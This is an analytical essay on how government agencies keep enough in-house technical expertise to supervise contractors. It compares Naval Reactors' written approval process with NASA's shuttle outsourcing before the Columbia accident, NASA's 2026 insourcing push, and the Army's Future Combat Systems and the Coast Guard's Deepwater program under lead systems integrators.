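At headquarters the letter goes to the "cognizant engineer," the person responsible for that part of the plant. This engineer asks other specialists for comments, consults more experienced colleagues, and often questions the Knolls engineers several times. The engineer then approves the valve, approves it with comments, or rejects it, and writes the reply.

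Before sending the reply, the engineer circulates it inside headquarters as what the staff call a "tissue." Some recipients must agree to it, while others only receive copies. Anyone in the second group can ask to join the first or suggest someone else, so a materials specialist whom the author forgot can still be added. The director gets a pink copy at the same time and can put the reply on hold, in which case the author and the section head usually have to satisfy the director before it goes out.

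Each reviewer considers whether the change is sound in the reviewer's own field and whether it is a good idea overall. The second question makes a metallurgist less likely to approve a valve that the crew cannot reach, even if its alloy is excellent. If two engineers cannot settle a disagreement, their section heads may try. If that fails, whoever still objects writes a dissent, and the director either decides or asks for more analysis. The reactor safety section reviews changes like the other sections and has no special veto, because every engineer is supposed to be responsible for safety.

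If the valve would substantially change what sailors do, a section that includes fleet operators on shore duty must also agree before it reaches a submarine. Headquarters may also have a crew try a new procedure under controlled conditions. If the author changes the reply in any important way, the people who have already agreed must see it again. If headquarters tells Knolls to do something different from what the laboratory proposed, the laboratory's engineers are expected to object when they see a technical problem.

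All of this happens in writing. In 2003 nobody could authorize an action by email, and staff had to document any official information they exchanged by telephone. Rickover believed that writing down an argument exposed weaknesses that people miss in conversation. The letters and signatures presumably slow ordinary changes, but a separate written procedure covers urgent equipment problems.

This process largely meets the policy letter's discretion test. The federal engineer can reject the proposal, can ask for more evidence without the contractor's permission, and has colleagues who can suggest alternatives. The process also fits Rickover's idea of responsibility, since one named engineer writes the decision even though many people must agree to it. In Naval Reactors, technical authority (the power to set, interpret and waive technical requirements) belongs to the managers of particular systems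 and components, under the director.

But headquarters does not normally check all the laboratories' calculations in depth. When it wants a closer check, it can ask one laboratory to review the other's work. Its engineers mainly need to know which assumptions to question and when to seek a second opinion, so headquarters needs far fewer people than the laboratories do. Headquarters engineers write specifications, judge proposals and inspect the results, but the laboratories do most of the detailed technical work. This differs from von Braun's view that a competent buyer must do part of the research itself.

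The second opinion may be less independent than it used to be. In 2003 a Bechtel subsidiary ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls, so each company's engineers could examine the other's work. Today Fluor Marine Propulsion runs both, according to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory*. The two labs still lead different projects, with Bettis responsible for the reactors of the Ford-class carriers and Knolls for those of the Virginia- and Columbia-class submarines. Their engineers may still be as willing to find fault with each other's work, but their employer now has less to gain when they do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear power, and its advisory committee on reactor safety also review the reactors for new classes of ship independently and in detail.

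### Letters to the director

The approval process deals with proposals that somebody has already put forward. To hear about problems sooner, the director relies on regular letters. In 2003 they arrived on this schedule:

- every two weeks from the heads of field offices and their technical assistants
- every two weeks from the general managers of the main contractors, and every four weeks from many of the managers just below them
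- every three months from the captains of nuclear-powered ships, or every month while a ship was in for maintenance

The heads of the field offices and the main contractors also talked privately with the director at least every two weeks. Because both groups report on the same laboratories, a director can notice when the contractor's general manager calls a test a success and the government's representative does not. Anyone who writes to the director must also discuss the subject with the responsible engineers at headquarters. Under Rickover, the government's representatives at shipyards and manufacturers wrote to him every week, and people there called them "Rickover's spies."

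Few layers of management separate the director from the engineers. In 2003 about 25 section heads reported directly to the director, usually with no more than two technical levels below them. Including field offices and main contractors, the director had about 40 direct reports, more than most management textbooks would recommend. This structure works only if the director understands the subject well enough to read quickly and the section heads settle most questions themselves.

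The laboratories have many of the same technical groups as headquarters, so a pump specialist at Knolls can call a counterpart in Washington directly instead of going through a contracts office. Responsibilities at headquarters overlap on purpose. A faulty pump concerns the section for that component, the section for fluid systems and the project officer for the ship, and each is likely to see a different part of the problem.

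The field offices check the claims in the letters. Their staff at the laboratories audit the work, administer the contracts and follow up on each deficiency until they are satisfied with the correction. At shipyards, staff often arrive unannounced on any of the three daily shifts, and they can stop unsafe work. When headquarters sends its own auditors, the team usually includes the people who wrote the requirements. During such a visit, a specialist may discover that shipyard workers interpret a rule differently than its author intended, or that they can hardly follow it.

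The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, spent 14 months in the early 1990s examining environmental, health and safety practices at Naval Reactors' laboratories and other sites. Naval Reactors' field offices had carried out 919 formal audits there over three years. The GAO also read more than 1,700 of about 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors, and most concerned small matters such as blown fuses and loose wires. The GAO found no significant deficiencies. This is better evidence than the office's own account, because the auditors had full access to staff and records. But they were examining safety and environmental practice, so their findings are little evidence of whether headquarters chose good designs or paid a fair price for them.

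### Fixed fees without bonuses

In 2003 Naval Reactors paid its three main contractors their costs plus a fixed fee, with no incentive or bonus awards. The Bell group had criticized this arrangement in 1962 for giving companies little reason to economize. Component suppliers usually had fixed-price contracts. The main laboratory contract still pays a fixed fee, and ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026) reported a billion-dollar addition in June on the same terms.

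A fixed fee suits a buyer that expects to give detailed technical instructions. The company earns the same amount whether headquarters accepts the first design or asks for more tests, so it has less commercial reason to argue about instructions. A bonus for finishing early could tempt a laboratory to play down a doubtful test result, and a bonus for low costs could make it resist an extra experiment. A fixed fee also means headquarters does not have to reduce good engineering to a few scores that decide the fee.

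The weakness that worried the Bell group remains, however, so Naval Reactors has to rely on its engineers to notice wasted work. They can compare a proposal with similar work on earlier ships, ask the other laboratory's opinion, or refuse to authorize a test. An agency that copied the contract without hiring comparable engineers would give up the incentive and gain nothing in return.

Competition also puts pressure on the company that runs the laboratories, because the government can replace it without building new laboratories. It did so in 2018, when Fluor won an open competition and took over from Bechtel. Such contests are rare and the contract can run for ten years, so in most years the engineers' supervision matters more than the threat of losing the contract.

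### Keeping design skills in use

Training and records cannot fully replace practice. Naval Reactors used to design new submarine propulsion plants often enough for each generation of engineers to work on one. The Department of Energy now puts the gap between designing the Columbia-class plant and designing the plant for the Navy's next attack submarine at 22 years, the longest in the program's history. The department warns that skills such as designing reactor cores would be hard to rebuild if the program lost them.

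Naval Reactors is asking for $96.6 million in fiscal 2027 for future submarine technology, partly to keep these skills in use. It plans to put some of the new technology into later Virginia-class submarines, which would give designers at the laboratories and shipyards real work before the next full design begins. Because it is asking for money, Naval Reactors has reason to stress what could go wrong without it. Its argument is still close to von Braun's, although here contractors' engineers do most of the practicing.

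The program recently showed that it can recover a skill after a long break. After nearly 15 years without refueling a Los Angeles-class submarine, its staff and contractors refueled two, USS *Cheyenne* and USS *Hampton*, with reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. Houston credited the work to expertise passed down through several generations of staff. The success is only partly reassuring, because refueling an existing type of ship is a different task from designing a new reactor.

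Houston told senators that it was also becoming harder to attract and keep qualified people, because employers throughout the economy want them. The department says it is requesting more money for program direction partly to bring the staff it funds back up to the approved 246 positions. It plans for only six more, or 252 a year, from 2028 to 2031, while those employees and their Navy-paid colleagues direct laboratories that have added roughly 2,500 people since 2003.

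## What happened when NASA moved technical work to contractors?

Naval Reactors inspects its contractors' work itself, but in the 1990s NASA handed much of the inspection of the space shuttle to a contractor. During the Apollo program, NASA's engineers had done research and testing themselves, as von Braun recommended, and the agency had relied on them to supervise its contractors. In 2003, seven years after the handover, *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth and its crew of seven died. Investigators found that NASA had lost expertise it needed, but they also found problems that hiring more engineers would not have fixed.

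### From oversight to insight

The Space Flight Operations Contract of 1996 made one company, United Space Alliance, the main contractor for shuttle operations. In principle, the company would provide oversight of production, safety, costs and mission assurance (checking that equipment will do its job), while NASA kept "insight." NASA uses "oversight" to mean inspecting a contractor's work directly and "insight" to mean following it through reviews and metrics. For example, a government inspector providing oversight might look at a repaired heat tile, while a government manager with insight might see a chart of how many repairs had passed the company's own inspection.

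NASA moved technical work to contractors so it could concentrate on research and development, and having one main contractor did simplify some of its dealings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the problems that followed. Experienced engineers changed jobs. The new contract needed more monitoring, and NASA filled the management posts with less experienced engineers. The agency came to depend on contractors for technical support, and on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to identify, track and resolve problems. This is close to the loss of in-house expertise that the Bureau of the Budget had warned about in 1962.

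NASA also cut more than half of its mandatory government inspection points, tens of thousands in all, to bring its inspections into line with ISO 9000. These quality standards are common in ordinary manufacturing, which the board considered a very different setting from the shuttle program. Fewer people were left to make a second or third check of the shuttle's systems.

Some of the analysis became narrower too. United Space Alliance was responsible for shuttle safety and delegated the study of hazards to Boeing. From 2001, NASA's own shuttle program no longer required Boeing to study how hazards in different parts of the shuttle might combine, so Boeing examined each subsystem separately. This approach was poorly suited to finding hazards that began in one part of the shuttle and damaged another.

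Outside reviewers did not see the danger at first. In November 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created after the fatal Apollo 1 fire, reviewed the new arrangement as NASA was putting it into effect. The panel concluded that streamlining the shuttle program had not created unacceptable risks. That may have been a fair judgment in 1996, when many people trained under the old system were presumably still at work. But a review in the first months of a contract cannot show how capable the staff will be after several years of retirements and transfers.

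By 1999, after several close calls, another group, the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team, was much more worried. It described a program turning into "a slimmed down, contractor-run operation." It found that managers were using past success to justify taking more risk, and that the contractor's goals could conflict with the program's. In 2002 a task force on the shuttle's future proposed that NASA, the contractor and an independent safety office each hold one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

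### Why NASA lost *Columbia*

About 82 seconds after *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the damaged edge and melted the wing's aluminum structure from inside. The investigation board's summary, reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), gives NASA's organizational failures as much weight as this physical cause.

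The board attributed part of the organizational failure to years of staff cuts and outsourcing, which had removed people with "hands-on systems knowledge" who could once check the program's safety. Safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. When they objected, they had to argue in meetings where the other side nearly always had more information and more analysts.

Tight budgets and deadlines also put pressure on the shuttle program, and would have done so even if all its engineers had worked for the government. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of its report, the board calculated that the program had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA had repeatedly taken money from the program to cover cost overruns on the International Space Station. Managers were also under intense pressure to deliver a section of the station by a fixed date.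 *Shuttle Fleet's Safe Return to Flight Is Key to Space Station Progress* (Li, 2003), testimony for the General Accounting Office, reported the board's view that NASA's ambitious goals for the station had contributed to the accident.

The managers also failed to use expertise they had. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team studied the foam strike. The board considered the team well led and thought it had the right knowledge. But the team's instructions were vague, and it had little direct contact with the mission managers. The managers had decided long before the analysis began that the damage was a maintenance problem, and they saw no need for photographs of the wing. The Navy had made a similar mistake with the titanium doors on *Seawolf*.

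The shuttle program's control over safety made it harder for anyone to challenge its managers. Safety offices at NASA's centers got their money from the programs they checked, so the shuttle program could decide how much safety work to buy. The program manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, a single official had safety duties for the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters, and was expected to independently assess his own activities.

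Several of these problems were older than the 1996 contract. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as routine. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, had criticized schedule pressure, a "silent" safety system and managers who accepted a defective seal because earlier flights had survived it. In 1990, the General Accounting Office warned that the safety offices' funding compromised their independence. So it is hard to argue that NASA would have avoided the *Columbia* accident by keeping the work in-house.

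The board did not mention the contract or outsourcing in its formal statement of organizational causes. Elsewhere, it linked the contract to the accident mainly through its effect on communication. The contract had added reviews, reporting lines and shared responsibilities to a program that already had trouble passing bad news upward. Outsourcing probably also made it less likely that someone inside NASA would question the accepted view of foam before the flight. Once *Columbia* was in orbit, though, the engineers studying the damage needed managers to listen to them more than they needed help from additional engineers.

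### What the board saw in the Navy

The board compared NASA with three organizations that had good records with dangerous technology. Two were Navy programs, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE. SUBSAFE is meant to keep submarines from flooding and to help them recover if they do. The third was the Aerospace Corporation, an FFRDC that checks Air Force rockets before launch.

The Navy started SUBSAFE two months after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963. The program restricted each submarine's depth and maneuvers until it passed an independent recertification. A program manager who wants an exception needs approval from two groups, one with final authority over the technical requirements and one that verifies that submarines meet them. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that he ran the office with authority over the requirements (Sullivan, 2003, *Statement of Rear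 Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). According to SpaceNews, he also testified that the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem.

NASA had written requirements too, but the board found that its managers could waive them more easily. The shuttle's program manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule, and also controlled much of the engineering and safety work that was supposed to check those decisions. In the Navy programs, the people responsible for a ship's budget and delivery date did not control the technical requirements.

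The board also saw a difference in how the two organizations treated disagreement. At Naval Reactors, if nobody objects to a proposal, managers are expected to look for its weaknesses themselves. The board's interviews suggested that dissenting opinions at NASA had difficulty reaching senior managers, even though staff could report safety concerns anonymously. A manager may learn of a danger from an anonymous report without having to answer the argument.

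The board concluded that NASA needed a technical authority independent of program managers, with full control over specifications, requirements and waivers. Staffing was only part of the remedy, because a program manager can still overrule a brilliant subordinate to keep a launch on schedule. Independent engineers also need to understand the shuttle, or they will end up approving whatever the contractor recommends.

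Naval Reactors is an imperfect model for this separation. Its engineers are independent of the managers who build the rest of the submarine, but its director is responsible for procurement and construction as well as design and safety. It also has no separate safety organization like the one the board wanted for NASA. NASA's benchmarking team had found that Naval Reactors did not need one because safety was so deeply embedded in its ordinary engineering. NASA could not assume the same of the shuttle program, so the board had good reason to recommend an outside check.

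### Bowman's advice

Admiral Frank Bowman, then director of Naval Reactors, testified at a House Science Committee hearing on October 29, 2003. In his written statement (Bowman 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*), he said he was not an expert on spacecraft or NASA and was not qualified to recommend changes there, but he thought the committee might learn something from how his own program worked. He emphasized clear authority, technical competence, careful training and personal responsibility, and warned that nobody could create such a culture quickly or by issuing orders.

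Bowman told the committee that an organization should not rely on an independent group "off to the side" to oversee safety, because such a group could create tension. "Safety must be in the mainstream," he said, according to Nextgov's *House science chair calls for space vision* (2003). He also said his office's flat structure let him hear about safety problems as they happened.

Admiral Harold Gehman, who had chaired the Columbia board, was more concerned about what would happen when attention faded. He complained that the system had needed help from top managers to resolve a recent dispute over whether NASA should have sent a crew to the space station. SpaceNews reported that he expected cost and schedule pressure to return within 18 months and wanted a permanent process for raising such disputes.

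The two admirals were describing different situations. Bowman could rely on managers who understood the engineering, while Gehman had just investigated an agency whose managers had ignored a group of capable engineers. A separate safety body makes more sense for an agency like the one Gehman investigated, at least until the agency has rebuilt its engineering staff.

Bowman's position also had unusual legal protection. When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan issued an executive order preserving the director's powers, and Congress later put its provisions into law. The director holds senior posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy. NASA could change its organization chart much more easily than it could give its chief engineer similar independence.

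### What NASA changed

NASA had begun to look at the Navy's methods before it lost *Columbia*. In December 2002, about six weeks before the accident, its benchmarking team suggested that NASA consider the Navy's approach to retaining knowledge, which included permission to hire more staff (NASA, 2002, *NNBE Interim Report*).

By August 15, 2003, before the board published its report, NASA had a plan for an Engineering and Safety Center at its Langley Research Center in Virginia that would give programs independent technical advice, according to hearing records from the U.S. House of Representatives. In September, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that changes NASA was promoting in its safety organization did not seem to address the board's findings. In October he noted that the Rogers Commission and the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team had already made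 similar recommendations (Boehlert, *Rep. Boehert Opening Statement at Hearing on NASA’s Organizational and Management Challenges*).

NASA later created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer, with senior specialists controlling the requirements in their fields. In 2006 it moved most of this authority to the engineering organizations at its centers. Engineers there could appeal a program manager's decision up a separate chain of command, if necessary to the head of the agency. The Engineering and Safety Center and the separate chain of command outlasted the shuttle, which NASA retired in 2011. But these changes did not guarantee that NASA would keep enough engineers to use the authority well.

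### Buying flights at a fixed price

NASA now buys many services, including astronaut flights to the space station, under fixed-price contracts with companies that design and own the spacecraft. NASA gives these companies fewer detailed instructions than it would under a cost-plus contract, and it may have less access to the design. But it still has to decide whether the spacecraft is safe enough for its astronauts.

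Boeing's Starliner capsule shows that under this arrangement NASA can miss a contractor's mistakes but is still willing and able to overrule the contractor. In December 2019, a software error kept an uncrewed Starliner from reaching the space station, and NASA officials later acknowledged that their oversight had been insufficient. In 2024, after some of the capsule's thrusters failed on its first crewed flight, Boeing argued that the astronauts could safely return in it. NASA disagreed and brought the capsule back empty. The capsule landed safely, so its return did not prove NASA right. NASA also had another company's spacecraft to bring the astronauts home, an advantage the shuttle program never had.

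In February 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, gave a much bleaker account of the agency's skills. In a workforce directive, which SpacePolicyOnline published in *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA’s Core Competencies* (2026), he wrote that dependence on contractors had "eroded internal capabilities" and made programs riskier. He estimated that it added well over $1 billion a year in overhead. He listed "artificial" limits on the number of civil servants among the causes, the same kind of limit that NASA's team had noticed the Navy relaxing in 2002.

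Isaacman was making the case for his own policy, and the directive offers little evidence linking outsourcing to poor results. It cites programs with disappointing costs and schedules but doesn't compare them with programs that kept more work in-house. Its account of lost skills is plausible, since Isaacman led the agency and had visited every center. But the directive doesn't distinguish fixed-price contracts from other kinds, so it cannot show which kind did the most damage.

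### Bringing the work back

The directive followed a large loss of staff. In 2025 about 4,000 of NASA's 17,500 employees, nearly a quarter, accepted offers to resign or retire early. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an FFRDC that the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, laid off another 550 people. SAN's *Why NASA wants to own its brilliance once again* reported that the departing employees had taken technical expertise with them, and that contractors made up three-quarters of NASA's staff. The totals do not show how many of those who left were engineers or which skills were lost.

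Isaacman's directive gave NASA's centers 30 days to identify expertise they lacked or had outsourced and propose which jobs to bring into the civil service. Contractors would mainly do temporary work, help with surges in demand and supply skills outside NASA's core. He also wanted NASA to be able to build and repair critical components. That goes further than the 2011 policy letter and is closer to von Braun's view.

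In the same directive, Isaacman told the procurement office to add "right-to-repair" terms to future contracts, and to existing ones where applicable, so that NASA could obtain the drawings, software, parts and tools it needed. Without these materials, even an expert NASA engineer may be unable to diagnose a faulty valve or make a replacement. But companies may charge more, or decline to bid, if they have to share designs they hope to sell elsewhere.

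NASA has begun converting contractor jobs to civil service jobs. In May the director of the Goddard Space Flight Center announced that the center would bring work in-house at a West Virginia facility that independently checks NASA's software, in a message that Cowing (2026) published in *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V*. In July NASA made a contractor's test expert, Ray Williams, a civil servant, according to SatNews' *NASA Converts Test Expert Ray Williams to Civil Servant* (2026). Moves like these make the experts answerable to the government and may keep their knowledge in the agency when a contract goes to a different company, but they do not add to the total number of experts working on NASA's programs.

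By September Isaacman was describing more active supervision. In a memo published by Cowing (2026) as *“Lengthy Note” From Jared Isaacman To NASA*, he wrote that NASA teams were visiting suppliers to speed up deliveries of valves and other parts for its Moon program, and that the agency was building some components itself when necessary. NASA was also helping the rocket company Blue Origin investigate a failure and rebuild its launch pad. Such work gives engineers practice as well as information, but Isaacman presented it mainly as a way to meet deadlines, and schedule pressure was also among NASA's problems before the *Columbia* accident.

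The same memo promised that in late 2028 NASA would launch SR-1 Freedom, a nuclear-powered spacecraft carrying the first American space reactor since 1965. Isaacman compared it to USS *Nautilus*, an imperfect first attempt that engineers would learn from. But Rickover's engineers had studied reactors for years before *Nautilus* went to sea.

It is too early to tell whether NASA is regaining more expertise than it lost. Its hiring page advertises openings at headquarters and eight field centers but does not give the number of people hired. In *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs*, Eisner (2026) reported that some employees told NPR they had lost staff and equipment they needed to build spacecraft when they were abruptly moved out of their laboratories. If they are right, the moves have made it harder for NASA to do more of its own work, which is the purpose of the hiring.

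## What happened when the Pentagon let contractors manage whole programs?

In 2003 the Army made Boeing the lead systems integrator for Future Combat Systems (FCS), its next generation of weapons. Boeing managed the whole program and shared in choices the government usually makes by itself, including a large part in deciding what the weapons would be. NASA, by contrast, had put a contractor in charge of daily work on a spacecraft that had already been flying for 15 years. The Defense Department canceled FCS in 2009, after spending about $18 billion. Critics of outsourcing blame the failure on the government's loss of in-house engineers, and auditors' reports partly support them.

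### Why the Army hired an integrator

The Army wanted to replace most of its combat systems with lighter ones, some unmanned, and connect them through a new information network. Soldiers would rely more on seeing the enemy first and less on heavy armor. The program included 14 major weapon systems and depended on at least 46 critical technologies. The Army planned to develop everything at once in about five and a half years, less time than it usually takes to develop a single weapon.

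*Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO, called the General Accounting Office until 2004), traces the Army's decision partly to how the Army was organized. The infantry, armor, artillery and aviation communities had developed their equipment separately, and later efforts to make it work together had little success. The Army also knew a lot about tanks but too little about networks and software, which would control an estimated 95 percent of the system's performance. And it lacked the people to run a separate office for each new vehicle. The Defense Department's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38 percent between 1989 and 2002, and much of the loss was in acquisition.

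Those cuts only partly explain why the Army turned to Boeing. They directly caused the shortage of people, but GAO did not trace the lack of network engineers to them, and the Army may never have employed many. A larger staff also would not have made the Army's branches cooperate.

In 2002 a study team under Hans Binnendijk of the National Defense University heard the Army's plans and objected to giving companies so much control. Its report repeated, almost word for word, the Bell group's warning about outside advice turning into technical decisions. Four years into the program, Kenneth Krieg, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, still called the strategy "experimental," according to Government Executive's *Officials describe risks in Army transformation program* (2007).

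### What Boeing did for the Army

The Army decided what a brigade with the new equipment should be able to do. Boeing and its main subcontractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), then worked with the Army to turn those goals into requirements for each vehicle and sensor. In an ordinary program the Army would have set those requirements itself. Boeing also hired and supervised the companies that designed the vehicles, and it helped lead the organization that tested the prototypes. Army test officials worried that they could not test independently while working so closely with the company.

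Boeing was a supplier as well as a manager. It wrote the basic software that every vehicle and sensor would need to communicate, and a separate Boeing unit won a contract for the software that soldiers would see on their screens. The Army later barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any more subcontracts on the program.

The Army and Boeing managed FCS through joint teams. According to a program official, the integrator had 28 representatives on the network team for every one from the Army. On the manned ground vehicle team, where the Army had more expertise, the ratio was about 15 to one. Some of the people on the Army's side were also contractors.

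Naval Reactors had about 18 laboratory employees for each headquarters engineer in 2003, so a lopsided ratio does not by itself show that the government has lost control. The comparison is rough, because the Army's figures leave out the companies that were designing the vehicles. The federal staff also had different roles. An engineer at Naval Reactors receives a written recommendation and can reject it, whereas the Army's representatives worked out decisions with the company. People who help make a decision are poorly placed to criticize it later. IDA had warned in 2004 that the Army's staff could not easily be both Boeing's teammates and its customers.

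The Army knew more about its subcontractors on FCS than it usually does. A prime contractor normally chooses its own suppliers with little Army involvement. For FCS, Boeing had to hold competitions, and the Army could veto the results. Army officials even helped choose a fourth-tier subcontractor to build a system to protect vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades. Nextgov's *Future Combat Systems* (2009) reports that Paul Francis, who led GAO's work on the program, thought this greater visibility had helped and should be considered for future programs.

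### Paying for effort

The Army's development contract with Boeing was worth $17.5 billion, including a fee of up to $2.3 billion, half of it fixed and half dependent on performance. Boeing had to make its best effort, but it did not have to deliver weapons that worked. To earn one installment of about $100 million, for example, it had to update an analysis of how effective the new force would be, but the criteria did not specify what the analysis had to find.

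Boeing could earn more than 80 percent of the fee by the critical design review in 2011, before the Army had seen what the prototypes could do. This was risky for the Army because, in the earlier weapons programs GAO had studied, development costs grew by an average of 28 percent, and more than two-thirds of that growth came after the critical design review. The Army replied that it wanted to encourage good work early. It also reasoned that companies usually put less effort into development because they make most of their profit in production, and that a well-paid integrator with no stake in production might correct this.

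The average member of the integrator's staff cost the Army about 25 percent more than a federal employee in the senior executive service, the top rank of the civil service.

Naval Reactors pays its main contractors a fixed fee without bonuses and relies on its engineers to notice wasted work. On FCS, the Army had fewer engineers who could do that, so it depended more on the fee, which rewarded plans and analyses more than results. Because FCS was weak in both engineering and contract design, it is poor evidence for choosing between von Braun's view of a competent buyer and Kelman's.

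The Army also became more dependent on Boeing over time. It had originally reserved the right to buy the finished equipment directly from the manufacturers, and this choice of who would build the weapons was one of its main sources of leverage. It gave that up in April 2007, six years before the main production decision, when it committed to using Boeing for early production as well. The Army cited Boeing's experience with the program. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) points out that any company already doing the job would have had that advantage, and that the Army's analysis never considered buying directly from the manufacturers.

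### Did the cost rise to $234 billion?

Some critics of lead systems integrators have written that the cost of FCS rose from $92 billion to $234 billion. The lower figure is close to the Army's own estimate in 2003. The higher one is the top of a range that the Pentagon's independent cost analysts produced in 2006. Their calculation included equipment that nobody had approved or funded, and the Army never accepted it. GAO set the estimates side by side in 2008:

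| Date | Who made the estimate | Billions of 2003 dollars | Billions, with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | Army | 77.2 | 91.4 |
| December 2005 | Army | 119.2 | 163.7 |
| May 2006 | Pentagon cost analysts | 150.5–162.7 | 203.3–233.9 |
| December 2006 | Army | 112.6 | 160.9 |

The Army's cost estimate jumped after the Army added four systems in 2004, then fell slightly when it dropped essentially the same four. Between 2003 and 2006, the estimate for nearly the same 14 systems rose by about 46 percent, adjusted for inflation. The Army's last estimate, in 2009, was $159 billion, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010). That was about 70 percent more than its first estimate.

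The Pentagon's analysts had been more realistic from the start. In 2003 they expected the program to cost $101.1 billion in that year's dollars, nearly a third more than the Army did. Within four years the Army's own estimate for the same number of systems had passed theirs. The analysts also expected the software to take more work than the Army had planned, and the Army's forecast grew from 34 million lines of code in 2003 to more than 114 million by 2009. Even though these estimates came from its own analysts, the Defense Department let the Army use the Army's lower figures in its budget requests.

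Government Executive's *Internal review finds cost of Army future combat program soaring* (2006) reports that the Army denied mismanaging the program and blamed the higher costs on changes in requirements and its attempts to get new technology to soldiers early. This explanation is partly right, since adding four systems was bound to cost money. But GAO thought some of the changes corrected a flawed plan. Calling them changes of scope also helped Boeing and the program. The Army took responsibility for the higher costs, Boeing received its full incentive fee at the next evaluation, and the program avoided the formal review that federal law requires when a weapon's unit cost rises too far.

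### Why the program ended

In April 2009 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, proposed canceling the FCS vehicles. He thought their designs, with less armor and more information, did not reflect what the Army had learned from close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. They also left no role for the mine-resistant vehicles on which the department had spent $25 billion. Gates also objected to Boeing's fees because they gave the government little leverage over costs. In June the department canceled the whole program and told the Army to stop relying on a lead systems integrator. The department's acquisition chief later wrote that it could not afford to develop and produce FCS.

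GAO's reports give several explanations for the trouble, and missing expertise is only one of them:

- The technology was immature. By GAO's count, all 49 of the technologies then considered critical were immature when development began in 2003. Six years later it was still unclear whether the network could work as planned.
- The requirements were unsettled. The Army started before it had defined what each system had to do, and it later changed its mind when the technology disappointed. It raised the weight limit for the manned vehicles from 24 tons to 29, for example, because an advanced armor it was developing did not work as well as expected. The vehicles then needed a larger transport plane.
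- The Army lacked expertise in networks and enough people to manage the separate parts of the program. GAO linked these shortages to the hiring of Boeing and to the Army's difficulty in overseeing the company.
- Senior Pentagon officials did not enforce their own rules. They approved FCS in 2003 although department policy called for mature technologies, and they never held the follow-up review they had planned for 18 months later.

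These causes overlap. An Army with more software engineers might have recognized in 2003 that it could not build the network in five and a half years. But the officials who approved the program knew that the technologies were immature, and knowing that didn't require software expertise. Ambition probably did as much damage as ignorance here, because Army leaders wanted the new force quickly and were willing to accept the risk.

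GAO saw a proposal to hire an integrator as a warning that the government might be pursuing "a solution that it does not have the capacity to manage," though it did not consider using one wrong in principle. On this view, the Army could have looked for a program its staff could handle or built up the staff first, but hiring Boeing let it put off that choice.

### Deepwater

The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, had a similar experience with Deepwater, a $24 billion program to modernize its equipment. Six years after the program began, GAO found that it had gone over budget and fallen behind schedule, and that the contractors had delivered equipment with significant defects. Eight patrol boats failed seaworthiness tests. The Coast Guard's commandant admitted that the service had relied too much on contractors to do the government's work.

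Deepwater is in some ways better evidence than FCS for the importance of in-house knowledge. A patrol boat is a familiar product, so it is harder to blame new technology for a bad one. The Navy also used integrators for the Littoral Combat Ship, and the cost of the first two ships more than doubled. But that program also lacked realistic cost estimates, and a good engineering staff could not have made up for that.

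### The doors and the reactor of *Seawolf*

The Army lacked network engineers, but the Navy already employed people who understood the danger in the titanium doors of USS *Seawolf*. In 1967 the Naval Research Laboratory published measurements of how titanium alloys crack in seawater. Two years later the corrosion scientist B. F. Brown warned that a prudent manager would test new materials that might crack this way before planning a program around them. The contractors and the program office apparently didn't know of this work when they chose the alloy for *Seawolf*.

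A program office cannot employ an expert on every material in a submarine, so it needs a reliable way to find one, which this office lacked. After the 1996 investigation, the Navy adopted the scientists' proposals for improving how it selected materials.

Naval Reactors was responsible for the reactor plant of the same submarine. Under its approval process, specialists at the laboratory and then at headquarters would have reviewed a proposal to use a new alloy. They could still have missed the problem, but several people would have had a chance to catch it. The program office had no comparable obligation to call the Naval Research Laboratory about the doors.

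The contrast suggests that an agency has to keep experts on staff and make consulting them part of its ordinary approval process. It does not show that Naval Reactors would have rejected the alloy. One mistake in one part of a submarine is weak evidence of how often each organization made mistakes, and much of the information about naval reactors is classified. Naval Reactors also had an easier task in one respect, because its two laboratories work only on naval reactors, while the people responsible for the rest of a submarine must deal with everything from torpedo tubes to sonar.

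### After the integrators

Congress began to restrict lead systems integrators while FCS was still under way. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2007 limited their use, and Congress later barred the Defense Department from hiring new ones after October 2010. The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 required the department to revise its purchasing rules to address integrators' conflicts of interest. In October 2010 Congress sent the president a bill to bar the Coast Guard, with some exceptions, from using integrators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010).

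An agency barred from using one kind of contract may still lack the engineers to do the work itself. In September 2009 the Army created an office to coordinate the programs that replaced FCS, and expected the office's own staff to do the engineering with help from FFRDCs or contractors. But it planned to buy the first three brigades' worth of leftover FCS equipment through Boeing.

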